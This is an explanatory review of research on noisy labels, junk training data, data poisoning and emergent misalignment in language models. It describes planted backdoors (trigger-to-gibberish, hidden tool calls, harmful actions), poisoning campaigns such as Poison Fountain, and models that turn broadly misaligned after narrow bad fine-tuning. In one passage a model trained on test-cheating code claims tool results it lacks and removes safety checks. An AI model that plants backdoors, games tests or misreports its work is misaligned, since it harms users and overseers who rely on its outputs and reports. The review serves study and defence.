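| 40% (a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one) | 86.7% | 77.7% |

The network reached 92.9% accuracy with clean labels. When 9% of the labels were wrong, random errors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while human errors lowered it by about five.

People tend to mislabel the images that are hard to tell apart. If most workers label trucks "car" when they see them from the front, most of these similar images get the same wrong label, and the network learns "front views are cars" as it would any other pattern. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more easily than artificial ones. Rolnick and colleagues had earlier found little extra harm from errors biased towards easily confused digits, but they assigned those errors to random images within each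 class.

The performance gap between human and artificial label errors depends on the task and the training method. On CIFAR-100, standard training did only 1.2 points worse with human errors than with artificial ones. On CIFAR-10, some methods designed for noisy labels did almost as well with human errors as with artificial ones, and one did slightly better with the human ones.

### When the test set is wrong too

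Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on a test set, which can contain the same kinds of mistake. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five workers reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a sample for the two largest sets. The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels they reviewed. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

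For ImageNet the figure was 5.8%, but that covers only the labels the algorithm had flagged. Experts who checked a sample of the remaining labels found fault with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, the image showed both the labeled object and another one, so the label was more incomplete than false.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that removing these errors left the published rankings largely unchanged. Among the mislabeled images alone, however, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers also simulated test sets with more errors by removing correctly labeled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once mislabeled images made up about 9% of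 the test set, up from 2.9%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models fit annotators' habits more closely, including their consistent mistakes. They leave open whether this happens during training or when developers tune their models to the test set. The method may also exaggerate the reversal. The corrected labels were those the algorithm proposed and workers accepted, and for ImageNet the algorithm drew its proposals from ResNet-50. This would favour that model, which rose from 20th to second, and perhaps its close relative ResNet-18.

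### Memorised errors can make a model easier to fool

Test accuracy also doesn't measure how easily someone can trick a model. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, studied classifiers that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. These classifiers give a wrong answer at each mislabeled training point. Ordinary inputs may never match those points exactly, so accuracy can stay high. But an attacker can take an ordinary input close to one of them and change it slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong.

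Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors by moving them no farther than some distance ρ. To bound it from below, Paleka and Sanyal cover the input space with N balls of radius ρ/2. If the training set is large enough, random flips put a wrong label in enough of the well-populated balls, and every input that shares a ball with a wrong label is within ρ of an error. They prove that the adversarial risk is at least one quarter once the number of training examples exceeds roughly N/η, times a constant and a logarithm, where η is the label error rate.

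The theorem requires an impossibly large number of training examples for realistic images. By the paper's estimate, it would need about 10^784 handwritten digits to explain an effect that appears in experiments with 50,000. The paper shows that no better bound is possible without further assumptions, and conjectures that neural networks have tendencies that make the problem worse.

Paleka and Sanyal claim that networks can memorise large amounts of label noise with no increase in test error. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but test error did increase in those experiments. Other theorists have proved that some models can fit noisy labels and remain accurate. The bound on adversarial risk holds whether or not accuracy suffers.

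Random label errors can make a classifier easier to fool, even though nobody chose where to put them. Paleka and Sanyal compared random flips with a poisoner who places wrong labels where they make the classifier as easy to fool as possible. Random flips produce at least half the poisoner's adversarial risk, which is the chance that a small nudge to an input can cause a wrong answer, if the nudges are twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The extra data is necessary because the poisoner can place one wrong label in each vulnerable region, while random flips land in some regions several times before they reach them all. This result concerns general fragility and doesn't mean that random errors could make a model give a particular answer that an attacker wants.

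Human labeling errors weakened networks' resistance to attack less than random errors did. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on the relabeled CIFAR images and compared them with networks trained on uniformly random errors at the same rate. With the 9% of human errors in CIFAR-10, the network was almost as hard to fool as one trained on clean labels, while uniform errors did more harm. The same set of human labels can therefore reduce accuracy more than artificial noise does, but reduce resistance to attack less. This is probably because people mislabel unusual images, which lie far from most others. A random error can fall on an ordinary image with many others nearby, leaving all of them close to a mislabeled example.

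### One mistake with many copies

Errors can also become consistent through copying. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, although electron microscopy is a real technique and biologists call certain growing cells "vegetative". ZME Science traces the phrase to errors in the optical scanning of papers from the 1950s and calls it a "digital fossil". A scanning program can produce such nonsense by, for example, reading across two columns and joining words from unrelated sentences. Abel (2025), in *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI*, blames a mistranslation as well as a bad scan, and reports that the phrase reached more than two dozen published papers and that language models have repeated it.

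A language model has little reason to continue "vegetative electron" with anything but "microscopy", because hardly any text continues it more sensibly. Correct doses on other pages can outweigh a mistyped drug dose, but vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist, so there are no correct pages to outweigh the false ones. Scientists who write with the help of a language model could unintentionally put the phrase into new papers, which developers might then collect as training data. Like other systematic errors, the phrase would be hard to tell from a planted one by its content alone.

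### When irrelevant data only wastes training

Spam, cookie notices, duplicates and off-topic pages may contain no false statements. The most obvious harm they do is to take up training time that could have gone to better text. Similarly, when Rolnick and colleagues diluted the CIFAR-10 image dataset with randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only about half as much as when they used mislabeled CIFAR-10 pictures. Pictures of pure static did no noticeable harm, presumably because nothing in them resembles a cat or a truck.

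Some irrelevant text is so easy for a language model to predict that it produces little loss. Training on it changes the model little and mostly wastes computation. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, measured how well existing language models predicted the pages its filters had removed. Repetitive pages were easy to predict because the models could continue a pattern once it had appeared. Pages removed for other signs of poor quality were harder to predict than the pages that remained.

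Waste matters most to a developer with a fixed budget. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that the team behind Gopher, an earlier language model, removed duplicates and low-quality pages and got better predictions from the same amount of training text. With a large enough budget, it may be better not to filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions of it, making many passes through the data. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted good text best when trained on the whole sample.

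Mohri and colleagues then added junk data on purpose. Random strings of letters hurt small models, but did less damage to larger ones. Web documents with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, even when the sample held several times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so it carries some information about which words belong together.

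These results don't show that junk is as good as clean text. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, and a model trained repeatedly on so little text will eventually stop learning anything new from it. Even the loosest filter removed half the sample. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter could become the best policy at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation, that is enough to train a model with about 70 trillion parameters on ten passes over the archive.

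Measuring how well a model predicts text can miss other damage. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise raised a model's prediction loss by much less than the noise's share of the data. They warn that the model may still do worse on the tasks it is later given.

### When irrelevant data teaches something

Irrelevant material wastes training, and it can also mislead the network if it regularly appears with a particular answer. Suppose a classifier sorts drugs into safe and unsafe, and most leaflets for the safe drugs come from one website that prints a cookie notice on every page. The classifier may learn to treat the notice as a sign of safety, even though every leaflet is accurate and correctly labeled. Duplicates can also give an error too much weight, since fifty copies of one page with a wrong dose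 count as fifty pages.

A model can pick up a style in the same way. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the training of four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). Their junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, replies and reposts. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then had a short course of training in following instructions. These are the scores of the largest model, Llama 3, on grade-school science questions that it had to reason through and on tasks with long documents:

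| Share of junk in the posts | Science questions | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

When the model answered science questions wrong, it had usually skipped its reasoning and replied at once. It may have learned to write like a short post while still knowing as much science as before. Xing and colleagues argue that the junk damaged more than the format of its answers. After further instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17 points below the original on the science questions.

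The term "brain rot" is stronger than the experiment can support. The experiment used only a few fairly small models, and training on the control posts changed them too. Llama 3's psychopathy score on a questionnaire-style personality test rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control posts alone. Training on junk alone raised it to 75.7, but an even mix of junk and control posts raised it only to 29.4, so it is hard to read the score as a steady response to junk.

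The quality of the posts also mattered less than the name suggests. In a second version of the experiment, another language model sorted the posts by content and marked superficial or sensational ones as junk. Training only on junk lowered the science score by about nine points compared with training on the better posts, but the loss disappeared when better posts made up a fifth of the mixture. Length doesn't explain everything either, because selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the score by 16.6 points. Xing and colleagues don't establish why popularity matters so much.

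Mohri and colleagues found that junk data improved their larger models, while Xing and colleagues found that it damaged their models. The two teams used the junk differently. Mohri and colleagues mixed it with ordinary web text from the start of a long training run, while Xing and colleagues took finished models and trained them further on a high concentration of it. Leaving some spam in a model's first training corpus is closer to the first case, and repeatedly updating a model on fresh social-media posts is closer to the second.

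## What can a small number of deliberately chosen examples do?

In one experiment, as few as 250 chosen documents gave a language model a hidden behaviour, even when they made up less than two millionths of its training text. The same amount of random error would probably have no noticeable effect. The behaviour was very simple, though, and later experiments with more complicated behaviours needed more examples. Outside the laboratory, several groups have tried, or appear to have tried, to plant training data, but there is much better evidence that planted pages affect chatbots through web search than through training.

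### Why chosen examples outdo random ones

Random labelling errors partly cancel out because they push the model in different directions. An attacker can choose examples that all push it in the same direction, target a single behaviour, and cover a subject on which the training set has little contrary evidence.

Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 photographs of vehicles, of which 150 show a truck from the front. If 100 labels, or 1% of the total, flip at random, only one or two of them will belong to front views of trucks, and the 148 or so correct labels will outweigh them. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip can use the same number to relabel 100 of the front views as "car". Two thirds of the front views are then labelled "car", and the classifier will probably learn that label for them.

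Clean data counteracts a backdoor even less, because the attacker uses a pattern that ordinary data doesn't contain. In the BadNets attack on image classifiers, no correctly labeled image had the attacker's patch, so none weakened the link between the patch and the target class. The network still learned from the clean images, so its accuracy on unpatched images stayed high.

A network also learns a backdoor more easily than random errors. It has to memorise 100 randomly mislabeled images one by one, which usually happens late in training, but it can fit 100 patched images by learning one rule, that the patch means the target class. Every step towards that rule reduces the loss on all 100 images.

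Clean-label poisoning loses part of this advantage. A picture of a cat with both the patch and the correct label "cat" produces little loss once the network can recognise cats, so the patch has little influence on training. This probably explains why clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, as NIST reports. Feature collision avoids the problem by targeting a single picture, because few other training examples are close enough to that picture to correct the network's answer.

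Innocent errors occasionally have the same properties. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is consistent, narrow and almost unopposed, although nobody designed it that way.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks on language models as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this becomes unrealistic for large models, because developers train them on more text and the same percentage therefore requires more poisoned documents. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which in a corpus of 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

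A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
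| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. For each combination of model and corpus, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

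Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

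The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents affected both to a similar degree. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

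Adding clean text probably fails to dilute the attack because none of it contains the trigger, so even a billion pages would provide no evidence about what should follow it. By contrast, a thousand correct pages about a drug can outweigh fifty false ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The researchers found the same pattern in experiments that needed less computing power. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive steps to learn the behaviour.

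They also tested fine-tuning, where an attacker might work through a contractor who supplies the data. Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Over the same range of dataset sizes, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch to German more than 80% of the time. But the required number depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number ranged from 20 to 90 as the researchers changed that rate.

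Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Writing nonsense is presumably much easier to learn than carrying out a plan of action, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model today. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether such backdoors would survive the rest of a developer's training.

The researchers' own tests suggest that some backdoors wouldn't survive safety training. In one test, they imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of this kind cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose corrections so precisely.

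### More complicated behaviours

Experiments in *SilentCall* (2026) support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but more were needed for the attack to work. The paper describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The planted behaviour was a hidden tool call, meaning that the model uses other software to do something its user didn't ask for. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

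The same runs showed no steady trend when grouped by poisoned share. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, where it varied a hundredfold. *SilentCall* also finds that the clean examples keep the behaviour tied to its trigger, so an attacker who adds more poisoned examples than clean ones can no longer keep the backdoor secret.

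In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful action planted during pretraining survived later clean training when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the action appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. An attacker who wants a reliable harmful action in a finished product may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

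An attacker can also try to change a model's opinions without using a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted comments in public discussions that favoured one of two named entities. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, went from preferring the favoured entity 55% of the time to 58% when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the tokens, 65% at 0.01% and 74% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced the effect to about 40% of its original size in the smallest model, and to less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

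Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models showing the planted behaviour more often after clean training. The difference may come from the kind of behaviour planted. Ordinary fine-tuning examples almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so they do little to correct the behaviour it sets off. But they contain plenty of ordinary answers, which could shift a general preference.

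### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the planted drug dose. Their attack needed no trigger because the false claims were meant to reach anyone who asked about the subject. They simulated poisoning The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

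The researchers started with larger attacks on 60 medical topics. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, the training data mentioned each topic well over 200,000 times on average, so replacing even half a percent of the mentions means writing more than 1,000 false ones per topic. The poisoned models were far more likely to produce misinformation on the chosen topics. They also produced more harmful content than a clean model on medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

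If half a percent of the mentions are false, there are about 199 honest mentions for each false one. But most pages that mention a vaccine don't contradict any particular falsehood about it, so far fewer than 199 contradict each planted claim, which may help explain why the attack worked. The wording of a question may matter too. If it resembles the planted pages more than the honest ones, the model may be more likely to continue with text like that on the planted pages.

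The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on these scores would have had no reason to suspect the data. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right option but still repeat a false claim when it writes freely. A broad benchmark may also have few questions on the subjects of the planted claims.

TechSpot points out that the finding also matters for misinformation that developers collect by accident. A medical myth that many websites copied from each other is an innocent error, but the copies all repeat the same false claim, as planted pages do, and could do the same harm.

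### What the same amount of random error would do

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If the same number of random tokens were scattered through the largest corpus without a shared trigger, the model would have no single pattern to learn from them. Ru and colleagues found that random noise raises prediction loss by less than its share of the data, so these tokens, at 0.00016% of the corpus, would probably have an effect too small to measure.

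With random corruption, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of their data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed the formula

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the size of the model and the length of training.

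Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if the corruption changes the training objective smoothly and the clean model is already at its best. In that case, a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the researchers suggest this is because a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples. Whatever the exponent, adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage, but it left the 250-document backdoor intact. Halder and colleagues tested larger shares of corrupted data than backdoor studies do, so the formula may not hold at 0.00016%.

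Random medical errors would also do less harm than the misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted. Typing slips in 0.001% of the tokens would turn 50 mg into 500 mg on one page and 5 mg on another, and many would fall on unimportant dates or names. A slip on the only page about an obscure drug could mislead a model, but it wouldn't combine with slips elsewhere to promote one false belief.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

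The UK AI Security Institute warns that almost anyone can write poisoned text, because language models train on so much of the public internet. A false page changes a model only if a developer collects the page and trains the model on it. The page can also affect a chatbot's answers if the chatbot finds it through a web search, but this doesn't change the model itself.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the article's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search rather than training, because developers can't normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the result within a day.

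Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in 2026, does target training. The 250-document experiment inspired the campaign, whose organisers regard AI as a threat and want to make models worse. They ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for developers, to pages of corrupted material. Red Hot Cyber reports that these pages probably include code with subtle logic errors. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes the technology news site The Register, whose anonymous source works for a major American technology company.

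That experiment supports the campaign less than it seems to. All 250 documents paired the same trigger with the same response, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. A varied collection of programming mistakes has no shared trigger and competes with an enormous amount of working code, so it is closer to random corruption, whose effect depends on its share of the training data. Many copies of one particular mistake might have more effect. So far there is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed any model, or that chatbots have repeated its faulty code after finding it by web search.

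Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns false associations, and might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. The developers say they want to make it more expensive to train on artists' work without permission, so that companies buy licences instead. In their own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to one prompt. The researchers poisoned those models themselves, so the tests don't show that a commercial image generator has been damaged in this way.

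People who plant data in these ways may see it as protest or self-defence, and an artist who alters her own pictures has an obvious argument for doing so. The altered pictures are still malicious data, but the term means only that they are intended to change a model, not that altering them is wrong.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Outside observers have inferred its aim with differing degrees of confidence. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice, writes only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026),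 from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls that intent almost certain. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network targets chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025), which suggests web search rather than training.

Lawfare recounts that in March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and reported that a third of the answers repeated them. But this doesn't show where the chatbots got the claims. In a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming. They attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

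A propagandist can fill a data void deliberately, so the presence of a void doesn't rule out intent. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research finding that hostile states may be doing this. An attacker who picks a neglected subject gains the same advantage in search as in training, because few other pages contradict the false one.

There is evidence that the network's pages could reach training sets. DFRLab found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is far more than 250, but the pages have no common trigger, and on well-covered subjects they compete with many honest reports. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed them, because the training data for the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

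DFRLab's tests of older material show that a model doesn't necessarily absorb text that is in a web archive. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce its articles. The crawler had also saved many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because it doesn't run the scripts that load the text. In the fine-tuning experiments, later training can weaken planted behaviour, though it may not remove it. This suggests that DFRLab goes too far in saying that only complete retraining can fix a model that has absorbed planted text.

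The model did complete one article almost word for word when given its opening sentence. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, published the article in January 2023 to promote a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. The completion shows that the model memorised the article, not that it would repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. This is the clearest case of Russian propaganda in a model's training, but RT probably wrote the article to mislead human readers rather than to change a model, so its presence in the training data may be an innocent error.

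## Why can narrow examples of bad conduct change a model's behaviour on other subjects?

In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad conduct also behaves badly on subjects the examples don't cover. This is probably because a general shift towards bad answers fits the examples more easily than a shift confined to one subject. It is much less clear whether honest mistakes can have this effect, because most experiments used errors that researchers had told another model to make.

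### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

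The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored, and had another model grade the answers. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model might answer that AI should enslave humanity. Other answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Nature Asia also reports the effect in other models, including one from Alibaba.

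The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. But nothing in the training data mentioned Nazis or medicine.

### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and use again.

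| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with code | Code with a security hole | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Code with a security hole, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | The same insecure code as in the first dataset | No |

The educational dataset contains the same answers as the insecure dataset but doesn't cause the broad effect, so insecure code alone can't be enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the requests make the difference because they give a non-malicious reason for the insecure code.

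A language model learns to predict an answer from the request before it. If a teacher asks for vulnerable code, a helpful assistant would write some, so the model can fit the example without becoming less helpful. But if a user asks for a working login page and the answer contains a security hole with no warning, a helpful assistant would be unlikely to have written it, so training has to make the model more like a writer who would.

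The datasets differ only in the motive a reader would attribute to the assistant. The researchers' own motives had no effect, since they compiled both datasets for the same reason and weren't trying to harm anyone.

The control also leaves open the possibility that the model learned carelessness rather than malice from the insecure code. It only compares insecure code that the user requested with insecure code that the user did not, and a careless programmer could also write the unrequested kind without warning the user or wishing them harm. Perhaps 6,000 security holes in a row, in otherwise competent code, look more like sabotage than sloppiness, but neither control tests this.

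Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational dataset was not as harmless as it had seemed. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions after they trained it on this dataset. But when they presented the same questions as class material, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, it once answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the result depends heavily on the model. In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent requests in the training data had mostly confined the bad behaviour to similar requests instead of preventing it.

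### Wrong advice about health, cars and money

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested more familiar kinds of bad answer than insecure code in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions, each with one correct answer, one obviously wrong answer and one subtly wrong answer. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

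The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Models trained on wrong answers showed substantial misalignment in every field, while those trained on correct answers passed. After training on bad car advice, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

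Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of that gap, because the researchers treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and models trained on the obvious errors gave more such answers. Still, the result counts against the expectation that the most conspicuous errors are the most harmful.

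The effect doesn't seem to depend on safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. The effect therefore can't come only from bad data weakening a model's learned refusals.

Bad conduct other than wrong advice can also spread to other subjects, sometimes in a milder form. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automated tests, it scored zero on the main misalignment measure. But it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

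### Mixing in good data, or adding it afterwards

A real dataset would rarely consist entirely of bad answers. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. The tests could miss rare or unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so lower shares are not necessarily safe.

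The test questions can also miss misconduct that depends on context. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the researchers told the model to put its answers in a programming template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

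In a similar experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 20% of the set. The model then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The word "fishing" works rather like a backdoor's trigger, although a developer could create this one by accident, by collecting bad examples that all concern the same subject.

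The broad effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 more training steps on secure code. Each step used four examples, which makes 140 in total, though the paper gives the number as 120. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so good conduct in one field can also spread to others.

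After 180 steps of retraining, a few kinds of misconduct had still not returned to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations for the same purpose. Misalignment then almost disappeared on the standard questions, but the programming template still produced it in 0.41% of answers, about ten times the rate without the template.

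### Do these errors resemble honest mistakes?

The wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' main experiments came from a model instructed to give them. They were innocent in that no attacker planted them, but nobody made them while trying to be right. An honest pharmacist gets most answers right, makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, and sometimes gives too little of a drug and sometimes too much. 6,000 confident answers that are all wrong look much more like the work of someone who wants to mislead or is joking.

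Many researchers already assume that it matters whether bad behaviour in training data is intentional or accidental. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts emergent misalignment from a dataset, and its rating model is instructed to assess whether the bad behaviour is competent and intentional, as opposed to random noise. Because the tool is built on the premise that this distinction matters, the paper is not independent evidence for it.

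Wang and colleagues also tested human-written material, including vulnerable functions from public software and poor answers to mathematics questions. The ordinary GPT-4o became misaligned only when it also became partly incoherent. After the researchers excluded versions that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset. Training on bad human answers produced only slightly more misalignment than training on good ones, and not consistently.

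Wang and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in style was the cause. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the datasets, often in ways that were hard to notice, the models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned. But incoherence could set in after only five to ten training steps, so the versions that passed the filter may have trained on too few mistakes for a fair test. They don't rule out that human data could cause the real effect.

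In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, using either the most popular or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

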